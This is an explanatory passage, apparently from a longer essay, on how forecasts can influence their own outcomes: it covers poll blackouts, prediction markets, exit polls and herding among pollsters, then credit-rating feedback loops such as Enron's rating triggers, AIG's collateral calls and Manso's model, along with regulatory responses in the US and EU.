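A national law has little power over foreign publishers. Spain bans new polls in the last five days before a vote, but newspapers in neighbouring Andorra have published them. The internet had already made France's one-week ban difficult to enforce by the 1997 parliamentary election. Belgian and Swiss media still publish figures on French election days, and the Commission des sondages complained about them in its two annual reports before the 2025 hearing. Hoynck called the figures fanciful and doubted that they had much influence. The estimated fall in turnout after foreign outlets published exit polls in 2017 suggests that he may underestimate their effect. The 2026 bill would apply French law to media in France that report foreign polls, but readers could still visit the foreign sites.

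Domestic publishers can also disguise a poll. The French Sénat's *L'encadrement des sondages en période électorale* (2022) describes "EmojiPanels" that a Spanish blog posted during the blackout before a regional election. The panels showed percentages for foods in the colours of the political parties. Spain's electoral commission decided this was a poll and fined the company behind it €3,000, the minimum.

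Prediction markets are harder to deal with than polls, because their odds change constantly without anyone conducting a poll. In March 2026, traders could bet on whether Sarah Knafo would reach the second round of the Paris mayoral election. Struct's *Will Sarah Knafo advance to the second round* shows that the market had 490 traders and was due to end on polling day, 15 March, so anyone could look up new odds on the Saturday before, when French media could not publish a new poll. PolymarketScan's *Paris Mayoral Election* lists seven related markets with about $3.4 million in trades in total. French law defines a poll as a survey of a sample of people, so it does not appear to cover odds.

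There is no evidence that these markets changed any votes in Paris, but odds can carry information from polls that the public never sees. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a French trader known as Théo bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump. He had commissioned private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and his bets helped to raise Trump's odds on the betting site Polymarket. Other people could see the higher odds but could not tell whether they reflected good information or only one trader's opinion. This would be a bigger problem during a blackout, when there are no new public polls for comparison.

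### Exit polls and election night

The evidence for restricting exit polls is stronger, because French voters overseas and some late voters in Brazil seem to have reacted to actual or nearly certain results. Germany and Britain allow people to publish ordinary polls until the end of a campaign but ban publishing exit polls until voting has finished.

In the United States, broadcasters set their own limits. On election night in 1980, NBC used exit polls to project Ronald Reagan's victory at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, almost three hours before polling stations closed in California. President Jimmy Carter conceded about an hour and a half later, while people in the west were still voting. Politicians complained that this had discouraged western voters and caused other candidates to lose their seats. Researchers disagreed about how much turnout fell, and could not easily separate the effect of the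 projection from that of Carter's concession.

In 1985 the main networks promised Congress not to use exit polls to call a state before its polls closed. The promise did not fully cover states with two time zones. In 2000 the networks called Florida for Al Gore about ten minutes before voting ended in the west of the state, and they later agreed to wait until the last polling station in a state had closed. The rule still lets them announce a national winner early if enough eastern states have voted. In 1996 they declared Bill Clinton re-elected two hours before California's polls closed.

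Broadcasters also have to prevent leaks. On the afternoon of the 2004 election, early exit polls that showed John Kerry ahead spread online and moved betting odds and share prices, but George W. Bush won. From 2006, the networks that shared an exit poll sent a few analysts to a quarantine room, where they handed over their phones and studied the first results without internet access. At 5 p.m. Eastern time they could send the data to their newsrooms, which had to wait for polls to close before indicating who was winning. During that wait, the networks relied on their staff not to leak the figures.

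Lawmakers can instead change when people vote, as France did in its western overseas territories, so that the media do not have to withhold anything. The US House of Representatives passed bills in the 1980s to close polling stations at the same time across the mainland, but none became law.

### What pollsters have to disclose

Disclosure rules make it easier to find and discount bad polls, but they do not stop polls from influencing voters. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires pollsters to state who paid for and conducted a poll, the exact questions, how and when they interviewed people, how they chose the sample, its size and precision, and how they weighted the answers. Frankovic and Jodice mention AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, whose members commit to releasing specific information with every poll. The British Polling Council has similar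 requirements, and its members must publish full tables, including the number of respondents before and after weighting, within two working days. Neither code requires pollsters to estimate how publication might affect the vote.

These disclosure rules help only if someone uses the information. In laboratory elections run by Boukouras and colleagues, selected polls still swayed voters who knew how the researchers had chosen them. Most people also hear about polls through the news, and the experts in the 2023 survey rated that reporting as low-quality in 43% of countries. Disclosure is probably more useful to specialists, who can warn everyone else.

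French pollsters give their regulator more detail than they give the public, because some treat their weighting methods as trade secrets. The regulator checks every published election poll, usually within a day or two. It also checks that pollsters apply the same weighting criteria to every candidate and keep them the same from poll to poll, because weighting is the easiest stage at which to manipulate the result.

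A newer problem is that bots can use AI to simulate human opinions in surveys, as the European Survey Research Association has warned (ESRA, 2026). A pollster that follows every disclosure rule may still not know how many of its respondents were bots.

### Herding

Readers often trust a result more when several polls agree. But pollsters may be reluctant to publish a figure very different from everyone else's because they will be embarrassed if it proves wrong. Herding means moving results towards those of other pollsters, either by adjusting the weights or by not publishing unusual polls.

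On the day before Britain's 2015 election, the polling firm Survation found the Conservatives six points ahead of Labour. Most other polls showed a close race, and Survation did not publish its result. The Conservatives won by almost seven points. An inquiry for the polling industry blamed unrepresentative samples for most of the polls' error but could not rule out herding.

Herding can be detected because honestly reported polls should differ by chance. In a close two-way race, a random sample of n people estimates the lead with a standard error of about 1/√n. For 1,100 people that is 3 percentage points, so about one poll in three should miss the true lead by more than 3 points and one in twenty by more than 6. If a dozen such polls all show the same lead to within a point, something other than random sampling is making them agree.

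The forecaster Nate Silver applied this kind of test to about 250 polls of swing states late in the 2024 US presidential campaign. Almost 80% showed the candidates within 2.5 points of each other. If every state had been exactly tied and every poll had interviewed 800 people, only about 52% should have shown a margin that small, and fewer if some states were not tied.

Polls can vary less than expected even if pollsters don't copy each other. Many pollsters weight their samples so that respondents' reported past votes match the last election result, which legitimately makes polls more alike. This similarity can still mislead readers who treat the polls as independent, because an assumption that most pollsters share can skew their results in the same direction.

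Suppose nine pollsters each interview 1,100 people. If they work independently, the average of their leads has a standard error of 1 point. Now suppose the first publishes its result unadjusted, and each of the others moves its own result two-thirds of the way towards the first. The later polls will typically differ from each other by about a third as much as independent polls would, so they look very precise. But the standard error of the average is now 2.1 points, and the nine polls contain only about as much information as two independent ones.

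Herding also makes each pollster that does it more accurate. In this example, the standard error of a later poll falls from 3 points to about 2.2, because the poll now combines two samples. A league table ranking pollsters by accuracy would therefore reward herding, even though herding makes the average worse. The same can happen when forecasters consult AI models with correlated errors, meaning the models tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction.

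Regulators can look for problems that are not visible in the published figures. Gaeremynck described the polling firm YouGov as his commission's most difficult case. After two meetings with the firm, one of the commission's experts could not reproduce a poll's results from the original documents. The commission made the *Huffington Post* publish a correction, although YouGov's results had been close to those of other firms.

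## How can a downgrade help cause the default it warns of?

Credit ratings can have automatic effects because many contracts and regulations specify what must happen when a rating changes, whereas no law gives a candidate extra votes for leading in the polls.

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a company or government is to repay its debts, so it is in effect a rough forecast. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most ratings. S&P's scale runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC down to D, for default, and plus and minus signs divide most grades into steps called notches. Ratings of BBB− or better are "investment grade", and lower ones are "junk". In the figures available around 2002, fewer than 1% of AAA bonds defaulted within ten years, while about 20% of BB bonds and 55% of CCC bonds did so within fifteen.

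A downgrade can make default more likely by setting off rating triggers, contract clauses that raise a borrower's costs or make debt or collateral due when its rating falls. It can also do so through hard-wired reliance, where a law, rule or contract obliges someone to act on a rating without judging it. Even where no rule applies, lenders may leave because they expect the downgrade to scare off other lenders.

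### Enron's triggers

A trigger protects a lender if the borrower weakens, and the borrower may accept it in return for a cheaper loan. Each trigger can be sensible by itself, but a company with many of them has to find a lot of money after a downgrade, just when it is hardest to borrow. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of firms reported having triggers.

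Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh-largest company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Other firms would trade with it only while they trusted it to pay. Its former president told Senate investigators that the business could not exist with a credit rating below investment grade, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003).

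On 9 November S&P cut Enron to BBB−, one notch above junk, which entitled a partnership to early repayment of a $691 million note. Larger triggers remained on the debts of two trusts, Osprey and Marlin, which owed $2.4 billion and $915 million with Enron's backing. Enron would have to cover these debts if its rating fell to junk and its share price was below $59.78 for Osprey and $34.13 for Marlin. The shares closed at $9.06 on 19 November, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* (2001), so a junk rating would now be enough to make Enron liable for about $3.3 billion. The company warned that it was unlikely to survive if a downgrade set off the triggers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Enron's Shares Fall on Debt Concerns* (2001).

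Enron's best hope was a merger with a rival, Dynegy, which could withdraw if Enron's rating fell. Fitch warned that without the merger it would expect to cut Enron deep into junk. The rating and the merger therefore depended on each other. An investment-grade rating might prove right because it kept Dynegy interested, while a junk rating would almost certainly prove right because it would drive Dynegy away.

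Moody's had faced this choice on 7 November, when it decided to cut Enron to junk. It told Enron the next morning, before publishing the decision. Enron's bankers hurried to offer more capital, and Moody's held off on the downgrade. The Senate investigators concluded that Moody's had responded to new information and not to improper pressure.

The reprieve lasted less than three weeks. Enron's rating fell to junk on 28 November. *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (de Rouffignac, 2001) reported that the downgrade would trigger the $3.3 billion in payments. Dynegy withdrew that day, and Enron filed for bankruptcy four days later.

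The downgrade probably affected when Enron failed more than whether it failed. Enron had already used up its $3 billion credit line and admitted overstating its past profits by almost $600 million. A company in that condition might have failed under any rating, though perhaps less abruptly.

### AIG's collateral

American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a bond defaults. Buyers wanted little collateral from AIG while its own rating was high. If that rating or the value of the insured bonds fell, AIG had to hand over more collateral, mostly cash, to show that it could pay.

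Based on its positions at the end of July 2008, AIG estimated that a one-notch downgrade by both S&P (to A+) and Moody's would let its trading partners demand up to $13.3 billion more, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008).

On 15 September, hours after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P cut AIG's rating by three notches to A−, and Moody's and Fitch cut theirs by two. Many healthy companies are rated A−, but under AIG's contracts the downgrades forced it to find another $14.5 billion in collateral, on top of the $16.5 billion it had reported posting by early August (both figures are from ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*). The next day the Federal Reserve offered it a loan of $85 billion. The government aid authorised for AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to *Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the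 GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

AIG was in serious trouble before the downgrades. It had invested cash from another business in mortgage bonds that had lost much of their value. By the previous Friday, some investors had stopped buying its short-term debt, according to *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report to Congress. The downgrades turned large losses into an immediate shortage of cash. Because the Fed stepped in, nobody can know whether AIG would have survived with its old rating and no rescue.

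### Forced sales and nervous lenders

US regulators began using ratings in the 1930s to decide which bonds banks could safely hold. By 2002, at least eight federal laws, 47 federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and rules referred to ratings by recognised agencies. If a downgrade forces many investors to sell the same bond, its price falls and its yield rises, even if they all think the agency is wrong. The borrower then has to offer a similar yield on new debt.

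Downgrading one company can force investors to sell other borrowers' bonds. During the financial crisis, agencies downgraded bond insurers, so the bonds those companies had insured lost their high ratings too. Banks that held these bonds needed more capital, and money market funds that could hold only highly rated assets had to sell in a falling market, according to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

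Lenders can do similar damage without any rule. A borrower that relies on short-term debt has to keep replacing old loans with new ones. As in a bank run, a lender who thinks the borrower is sound may still refuse to renew if it expects others to leave. Because every lender sees the rating, lenders can give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, as with the public forecast in Morris and Shin's model.

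### Two accurate ratings for one firm

In a model published in 2013, Manso studied a rating agency that has no bias and wants only to be accurate. A firm's cash flow rises and falls at random, and the firm pays more interest when its rating is lower. Shareholders can cover a shortfall themselves in the hope that cash flow will recover. When it falls so low that the chance of recovery is no longer worth the money, they stop paying and the firm defaults.

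A lower rating raises the interest a firm pays, so its shareholders default sooner, at a higher level of cash flow. Because default is now more likely, an accurate agency has to require a higher cash flow for each grade. Stricter ratings and earlier default therefore reinforce each other. If the firm paid a fixed rate of interest, this feedback would not occur and only one set of ratings could be accurate.

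This invented example has the same loop but leaves out the shareholders' calculation. A firm's earnings next year are equally likely to be any amount from $5 million to $15 million, and it defaults if they don't cover its interest. The agency has four grades, each representing a range of default risk.

| Rating | Risk it stands for | Interest due | Actual risk, earnings $5m–$15m | Actual risk, earnings $4.4m–$14.4m |
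|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Under 10% | $5.5m | 5% | 11% |
| Good | 10–20% | $7.2m | 22% | 28% |
| Fair | 20–30% | $8.5m | 35% | 41% |
| Weak | Over 30% | $10m | 50% | 56% |

If the firm's earnings range from $5 million to $15 million, a "strong" rating is accurate, because it keeps the interest at $5.5 million and the risk of default at 5%. A "weak" rating is also accurate, because it raises the interest to $10 million and the risk to 50%. The two middle ratings understate the risk they create. "Strong" and "weak" are therefore both fixed points, and the firm is ten times as likely to default if it is rated "weak" as if it is rated "strong".

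Manso calls the outcome with the lowest default risk the soft-rating-agency equilibrium and the one with the highest the tough-rating-agency equilibrium. The soft agency's high ratings are as accurate as the tough agency's low ones, so "soft" here does not mean that the agency inflates its ratings.

Now suppose business gets slightly worse. If earnings range from $4.6 million to $14.6 million, "strong" is still accurate, with a default risk of 9%. If they slip by another $0.2 million, the risk under "strong" becomes 11%, so the agency cuts the firm to "good". The higher interest that comes with "good" raises the risk to 28%, which calls for "fair". The interest at "fair" raises it to 41%, which calls for "weak", and the interest at "weak" raises it to 56%. The firm has fallen three grades, and its default risk has gone from 9% to 56%. With fixed interest, the same bad news would have raised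 the risk by only two points. Traders and agencies call this a credit cliff.

Regaining the higher rating takes a larger change in earnings than losing it did. If the agency changes a rating only when it no longer matches the risk, the firm will stay at "weak" until the bottom of its earnings range passes $7 million. Its average earnings would have to rise from $9.4 million to more than $12 million to undo the effect of losing $0.2 million.

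Only some firms have two accurate ratings. Manso's model has one equilibrium if cash flow follows a standard random growth process, but it can have three if cash flow tends to return to an average. In the example with three, average cash flow is 1, and interest after tax is 0.75 with a good rating and 1.3 with a bad one, so a firm with a bad rating owes more in interest than it earns in a typical year. Expected losses from bankruptcy are close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the firm's value in the tough one.

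The soft equilibrium is better for everyone in the model because bankruptcy is the only source of waste. Manso acknowledges that this could change if managers also chose investments, because fear of a tough agency might stop them from gambling with their lenders' money.

### When two agencies compete

The effect of competition between agencies depends on which rating a contract uses when they disagree. Suppose two agencies both rate the firm in the table "strong", and its interest depends on the lower of its two ratings. If one agency switches to "weak", the interest rises to $10 million and the risk of default to 50%, which makes the new rating right and the rival's wrong. If both start at "weak", neither can gain by switching to "strong", because the lower rating still sets the interest. Under this rule, competition for accuracy leads to the tough equilibrium.

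If the contract uses the higher rating, the same reasoning leads to the soft equilibrium. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts with triggers, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average, so explicit triggers don't clearly favour either outcome. The danger is greater when lenders respond to both ratings and one tough agency is enough to push the firm into default, because only the tough equilibrium then survives.

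These results assume that agencies compete to be accurate. Companies usually pay for their own ratings, so agencies may also compete by being generous. Patient agencies could learn to avoid the tough equilibrium if they expected to face the same choice many times. Manso's main results exclude this possibility.

### When lenders are short of cash

In Manso's model, the rating changes the interest the firm pays, and the firm reacts to that. *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016) focuses on lenders who react to each other. In its model, a government has short-term debts, and each lender decides whether to withdraw or wait. The government defaults if its available cash cannot cover the withdrawals.

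A lender will wait for repayment only if the chance of getting it is at least λ. For example, λ is 0.8 when the lender can choose between $80 now and a later payment, worth $100 today, that arrives only if the government survives. λ rises when lenders badly need cash. Without a rating agency, the government in this model defaults whenever its cash covers less than a share λ of its short-term debt, so a higher λ means more defaults.

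The model then adds an agency that issues a good or a bad rating and cares only about being right. When λ is high, the only lenders still willing to wait are those whose own information is encouraging. A good rating adds little to what they believe, while a bad one contradicts it and may persuade them to leave. Bad ratings therefore affect the outcome more, which makes them more likely to come true and more attractive to the agency. It gives more of them than an outside observer with the same information would, and defaults increase.

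When λ is low, the lenders about to leave have discouraging information instead, so a good rating affects them more and the agency reduces the risk of default. Agencies therefore raise default risk when it is already high and lower it when it is low.

If the agency's information is less precise than a typical lender's, ratings also have no effect over a middle range of λ. For example, when the agency's possible error is one and a half times a lender's, that range is 0.25 to 0.75.

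Taken literally, the reassuring part of the result holds only if λ is below a half, meaning that lenders who leave get less than half of what they expect from being repaid later. That seems unusual for short-term loans to governments, so the harmful part may matter more in practice. The model is also very simple, with two ratings and one decision. But it gives a reason why ratings could look generous in booms and harsh in crises even if agencies don't want to please or punish anyone.

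### What do ratings do to lenders' beliefs?

Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, tested the coordination channel with 230 students in Barcelona. In each of 15 rounds, students in groups of five decided whether to lend 100 points to a firm. The firm's own funds ranged from −400 to 200 points, and each student received a private estimate of them, accurate to within 30 points.

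A firm with at least 300 points after borrowing took a safe project that repaid lenders 200 points with 90% probability. A firm with between 0 and 300 points took a risky project that repaid them with 20% probability, and a firm below zero defaulted. A firm that started with −100 points would default if nobody lent to it, but could take the safe project if all five lenders did.

Half the students also saw a rating, which was A if the firm's funds were at least −31 and B if they were lower. B-rated firms had an average of 0.40 lenders out of a possible five, compared with 0.83 for similar firms when students saw no rating. B-rated firms were also more likely to default than similar unrated ones. An A rating raised the average number of lenders from 4.03 to 4.33, though the difference was significant in only one of two tests.

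The students had stated their beliefs before each decision. Near the cut-off, those who saw a B expected fewer of the others to lend, and those who saw an A expected more. Their beliefs about the firm's funds did not differ significantly from those of students without ratings. Bayona and colleagues conclude that ratings worked mainly by changing what lenders expected of each other. But the comparison of beliefs about funds combines responses to both ratings, and students were somewhat more optimistic after an A and somewhat more pessimistic after a B. These shifts could partly cancel out, so the ratings may also have worked by changing beliefs about the firm's funds.

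The instructions also said that the agency expected a B-rated firm to default and its lenders to get nothing back, though real downgrades are rarely so blunt. Overall, the ratings did more good than harm in this experiment, because more firms took the safe project and defaults did not increase significantly.

### Separating the rating from the news

When a firm's borrowing costs rise after a downgrade, the cause may be the downgrade itself or the bad news behind it. Researchers have tried to separate the two by looking for cases in which a rating, or its legal force, changed without any news about the firm.

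The clearest case began in 2003, when US regulators recognised a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, for use in investment rules. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields then fell for firms that Dominion rated more highly than other agencies did. A rating one notch better was associated with a fall of about 0.39 percentage points. Investors could already see Dominion's ratings and only their legal status had changed, so this is good evidence that writing ratings into investment rules affects borrowing costs.

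Manso cites two other cases. In 1982 Moody's divided its grades more finely, so that a firm rated A became A1, A2 or A3, and bond yields moved accordingly. The finer grades revealed more of what Moody's thought about the firms, though nothing at the firms had prompted the change. In 2005 Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices treated bonds on which agencies disagreed. Some bonds moved from junk to investment grade under the new rule, and their prices rose although no agency had changed its rating.

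Rating agencies have generally been reluctant to rate a company above its own government, so a government downgrade can automatically lower the ratings of the country's strongest companies. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida et al., 2017) compares these companies with similar ones whose ratings were low enough to escape the limit. After a government downgrade, the companies at the limit cut investment and borrowed less than the others. Both groups faced the same weak economy, so the lower ratings probably caused much of the difference, although the strongest companies may also have closer ties to the government.

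None of this research shows how many defaults downgrades cause. An extra 0.39 percentage points on $1 billion of debt costs $3.9 million a year, which most large companies can afford. A downgrade is likely to be decisive only if the borrower is already weak and has large triggers or a lot of debt to renew soon. There are too few such cases to separate the effect of the downgrade from that of the borrower's other problems.

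### Did the agencies make the euro crisis worse?

On 27 April 2010 S&P cut Greece's credit rating by three notches to junk. Nine days later the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, wrote a joint letter questioning the role of rating agencies in spreading crises. According to Holden and colleagues, the two leaders complained that an agency had downgraded Greece before anyone knew the terms and size of its rescue package.

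The charge is plausible. Greece had to keep renewing its debt and investors were nervous, and in Holden and colleagues' model a bad rating does most harm under those conditions. The European Central Bank (ECB) also had a rule that it would accept government bonds as security for loans to banks only if at least one recognised agency rated them investment grade. If the other agencies had followed S&P, banks could no longer have used Greek bonds as security. The ECB suspended the rule for Greece on 3 May.

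But investors had lost confidence before S&P acted. Greece had admitted that its deficit was far larger than it had reported, and it formally asked for a rescue four days before the downgrade. Its ten-year bonds already yielded about 9%, roughly three times Germany's. On this view, the agencies were following the market and could hardly have started the panic.

Both accounts can be partly right. In *Sovereign credit ratings and financial markets linkages* (2012), a study of European countries, Afonso, Furceri and Gomes found that yields rose after negative rating announcements. Over one to two weeks, changes in ratings and changes in yields each helped to predict the other. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but it could also appear if agencies and investors reacted to the same news at slightly different speeds.

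A self-fulfilling downgrade would look just as accurate afterwards as an independent forecast, so we can't tell from Greece's default in 2012 whether the downgrades helped cause it. Spain is a more useful comparison. In the summer of 2012 its ten-year yields rose above 7%, and the ECB then promised to buy the bonds of governments in trouble if they met certain conditions. In October S&P cut Spain's rating by two notches, to just above junk, yet by the end of the year its yields were lower than before the cut. Once the ECB stood ready to buy, lenders had less reason to fear that others would pull out, and the downgrade did little visible harm.

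## What do rating agencies and their regulators do about the feedback?

When a downgrade would itself weaken a borrower, the rating agency has to decide whether to count that damage in the rating. Take an invented company with a 10% chance of falling to junk within a year. If it keeps its rating, it has a 1% chance of default. If it falls to junk, the chance would normally be 10%, but rating triggers raise it to 50%. Its total risk is

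0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%,

compared with 1.9% if it had no triggers.

An agency that ignores the triggers understates the risk by about two-thirds. But if any risk above 5% counts as junk, an agency that includes the triggers has to downgrade the company at once, and the downgrade raises the risk to 50%. Junk is the only accurate rating, even though publishing it harms the company.

### Counting the triggers

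The year after Enron failed, Moody's (2002) said that it takes rating triggers into account when it sets a rating, and that it will not hold back a downgrade because of the harm a trigger might do. If a company has especially dangerous triggers, Moody's assumes that they go off, that the company loses its backup credit lines and that lenders demand early repayment. The company must be able to survive this without new borrowing from those lines.

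This test is stricter than weighting the damage by its probability, as the example above does. A company fails the test if it would survive with a high rating but not with a low one, even if the high rating would have been accurate. In Manso's terms, Moody's leans towards the tough equilibrium. But the policy warns companies early, while they may still have time to renegotiate. The energy companies Dynegy, El Paso and Williams refinanced debt to remove triggers. Northern Border Partners decided that this would cost too much. If its rating fell to junk, it would have to offer to buy back $475 million of notes, and making the offer would put it in default on its bank loan.

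Holding back would also do harm. People would lend to the company relying on a rating that the agency knew was too high. Once investors suspected this, they would trust the agency's other high ratings less.

When S&P Global Ratings judges whether a company has enough cash, it does not assume that banks will extend the company's credit lines, however high the company's rating, according to the agency's *Methodology And Assumptions* (2019). Otherwise a good rating could depend partly on credit that the company would lose if it lost the rating.

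An agency can take into account only the triggers it knows about. The 675 companies that reported triggers to Moody's had 2,819 of them, and had disclosed only 22.5% in their filings with the US securities regulator. They had disclosed 42% of the effects that raised their interest costs, but only 6% of those that required collateral or similar guarantees. Some companies discovered triggers they had not known about. Moody's promised to keep undisclosed triggers confidential but to reflect them in its ratings, and to treat a refusal to answer as a bad sign.

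Since 2009, US accounting rules have required companies to report how much more collateral they would owe on derivatives if their rating triggers went off. Investors can then allow for a credit cliff in advance, but nervous lenders can also see where it is. Removing triggers hurts the parties they protect. GlobalCapital's *Moody's gets tough on amending rating triggers in ABS documentation* reported that when parties to securitisations, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, amended their contracts to get around triggers, Moody's called the changes bad for credit quality.

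### Warnings before a downgrade

Agencies can also warn that a rating may change. S&P Global Ratings' *Top 10 Investor Questions on Our Ratings Process* (2020) describes outlooks and S&P's watch list, CreditWatch, as ways to do this. An outlook gives the likely direction of a rating over the next year or two, and S&P makes it negative when it sees at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade. Watch lists are for more urgent cases, and a CreditWatch placement normally means at least an even chance of a change within 90 days.

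These warnings are useful because most contracts and regulations refer to the rating, not the outlook. An agency can therefore use a negative outlook to warn lenders of a danger without making any debt fall due. The borrower gets time to act, and may avert the danger by doing so.

But investors can react before a downgrade. Hull, Predescu and White (2004), in *The relationship between credit default swap spreads, bond yields, and credit rating announcements*, found that Moody's reviews for a possible downgrade contained significant new information for the market, while the downgrades did not. A watch list may therefore spread out the reaction, but it can also start a loss of confidence earlier, even if no downgrade follows.

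S&P increasingly tells companies what would change their ratings. Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*, studied more than 20,000 of its reports from 2008 to 2020 and found that 75% now state thresholds for financial ratios, such as debt relative to earnings. They conclude that S&P doesn't apply the thresholds mechanically, but that the thresholds aren't just symbolic. Like a central bank's unemployment threshold, they partly reveal how the forecaster will react to news. A company that sees it is close to a threshold can cut its debt, or it can manage that particular ratio and let other risks grow.

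### Slow ratings

Agencies say they rate "through the cycle", which means they try to ignore changes they expect to be temporary. A manufacturer whose profits fall in every recession may keep the same rating throughout. This reduces the number of temporary downgrades that set off triggers or forced sales.

Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics*, compared actual ratings with those that a statistical model predicted from companies' accounts. Ratings were stable partly because the agencies took a long view, but more because they were reluctant to act. They changed a rating only when it was well out of line with the prediction, and then moved it only part of the way towards the prediction. One downgrade was therefore a fairly good sign that another would follow.

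The drawback is that ratings can be badly out of date when a borrower deteriorates quickly, as Enron's were. S&P still rated Lehman Brothers A on the day it failed. Late downgrades also tend to be large, which can set off several triggers at once.

Moody's once proposed "transition" ratings that would change in steps as a takeover or similar deal became more likely. It dropped the plan because investors wanted stable ratings, particularly around the line between investment grade and junk, according to GlobalCapital's *Moody's Decides Not To Issue Transitional Ratings*. Many investors had portfolio rules based on ratings, so they would have had to sell after a downgrade and perhaps buy back after a reversal. Such rules make ratings less accurate in the short run because they give the agency a reason to delay changes.

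Committees slow the process further. An analyst proposes a rating and a committee votes on it, which makes it harder for a borrower to sway the result by charming or threatening one person. The borrower can usually appeal if it has new information. An appeal can correct the agency's mistake, but it also gives a borrower in trouble a chance to delay the decision.

### Friday evenings

In November 2011, during the euro crisis, S&P mistakenly sent some subscribers a message suggesting that it had downgraded France. European markets were still open, and S&P took almost two hours to correct the mistake. French bonds were already falling that day, so it is hard to say how much damage the message did, but the episode strengthened the case for rules on timing.

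The European Union adopted such rules in 2013. An agency must review each government's rating at least every six months and publish a calendar each December for the year ahead. It can set at most three dates a year for an unsolicited rating (one the government did not request), and each must be a Friday. It also cannot announce that it is revising its ratings of a group of countries without publishing a report on each one, according to *Article 8a Sovereign ratings* on the website of ESMA, the EU authority that supervises the agencies.

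Agencies publish on Fridays after European markets close, so investors have the weekend to read the reasons. This may prevent some panic selling, but investors can still sell on Monday.

The agency also has to tell the government at least one full working day in advance, so that it can point out factual errors. On 5 August 2011, S&P sent the US Treasury a draft of its decision to remove the country's AAA rating. Within hours, officials found that S&P had overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion. S&P corrected the figure but still downgraded the United States that evening. Advance notice also means that some people know about a price-moving decision a day before everyone else.

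A strict calendar would force agencies to keep ratings they no longer believed. They may therefore depart from it when they need to publish important information promptly, if they explain why in detail. ESMA's *Deviations from the sovereign ratings calendar* (2023) says that they need no prior approval but should not deviate routinely. They can also let a scheduled date pass without publishing anything.

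Scheduled reviews also attract speculation. Before Fitch's review of France in August 2026, Euronews' *Fitch to unveil France rating* (2026) quoted a bank economist who thought no change was the most likely result but could not rule out a negative outlook. Investors know the date of a review but still have to guess the decision, and they can trade on their guesses.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

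Better timing doesn't remove rules that force investors to sell after a downgrade. In 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, published principles for reducing reliance on ratings. The board wanted regulators to remove ratings from laws where they could, and banks and investors to assess credit risk themselves. It also wanted central banks to avoid rules that automatically exclude an asset after a downgrade.

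The United States went furthest. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to ratings in their regulations with other standards. Bank regulators redefined "investment grade" to mean that the risk of default is low and full, timely repayment is expected, and each bank must judge this for itself. Money market funds must likewise decide whether an investment carries minimal credit risk. For loans to foreign governments, US banks' capital requirements now depend partly on risk scores from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, so a different forecast is now written into the rules.

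The best evidence of what happens when a rating loses its legal force comes from a change made by state insurance regulators. In 2009 they stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for certain mortgage bonds and hired a firm to estimate losses on the bonds instead. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that insurers then became much more likely to keep these bonds after a downgrade than to keep other downgraded assets, so the reform reduced forced selling. But it also removed most of the capital that insurers had to hold against unexpected losses on the bonds, and they bought more of the risky ones.

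Market prices are another possible substitute for ratings. Moody's publishes ratings inferred from market prices, and its *MIR Methodology* reports that these are much more volatile than the agency's own ratings. A rule based on prices might strengthen the feedback, because a fall in price could force further sales.

Europe has kept more of the old system. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) still lets banks and insurers use ratings for regulatory purposes if a registered agency issued them. A 2013 amendment set a goal of deleting references to ratings from EU law by 2020 if regulators could find suitable alternatives, but the references remain.

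Under the standard EU capital rules, for example, a corporate loan has a risk weight of 20% if the borrower is rated AA− and 50% if it is rated A+. At the basic requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, this one-notch downgrade raises the capital needed for a €100 million loan from €1.6 million to €4 million. Larger banks can use their own models for many loans, and all banks are supposed to do their own checks, but the standard rules still have the cut-off.

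The ECB has also kept its ratings rule for the bonds it accepts as collateral. The rule uses the best available rating, so one agency's low rating cannot exclude a bond that another rates highly enough. In April 2020, when the pandemic threatened to cause many downgrades, the ECB agreed to keep accepting bonds that fell from investment grade to as low as BB. As with Greece in 2010, it relaxed the rule when applying it would have been most dangerous. This flexibility helps in a crisis, but banks cannot be sure beforehand that the ECB will relax the rule.

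Legislators have less influence over private contracts. Many funds promise clients that they will hold only investment-grade bonds, and bond index providers use ratings to decide what to include. Clients can check the funds' promise more easily than a promise to use judgement. Reliance on ratings has fallen a lot in US federal rules, less in European ones and probably least in fund mandates.

### The downgrades of 2025

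On Friday 16 May 2025, after US markets had closed, Moody's cut the United States from Aaa, its highest rating, to Aa1. Fitch downgraded France from AA− on 12 September, and S&P did the same on 17 October. KBRA (2025), a smaller agency that rated France higher, cut it from AA to AA− in December. All four agencies had warned that they might downgrade.

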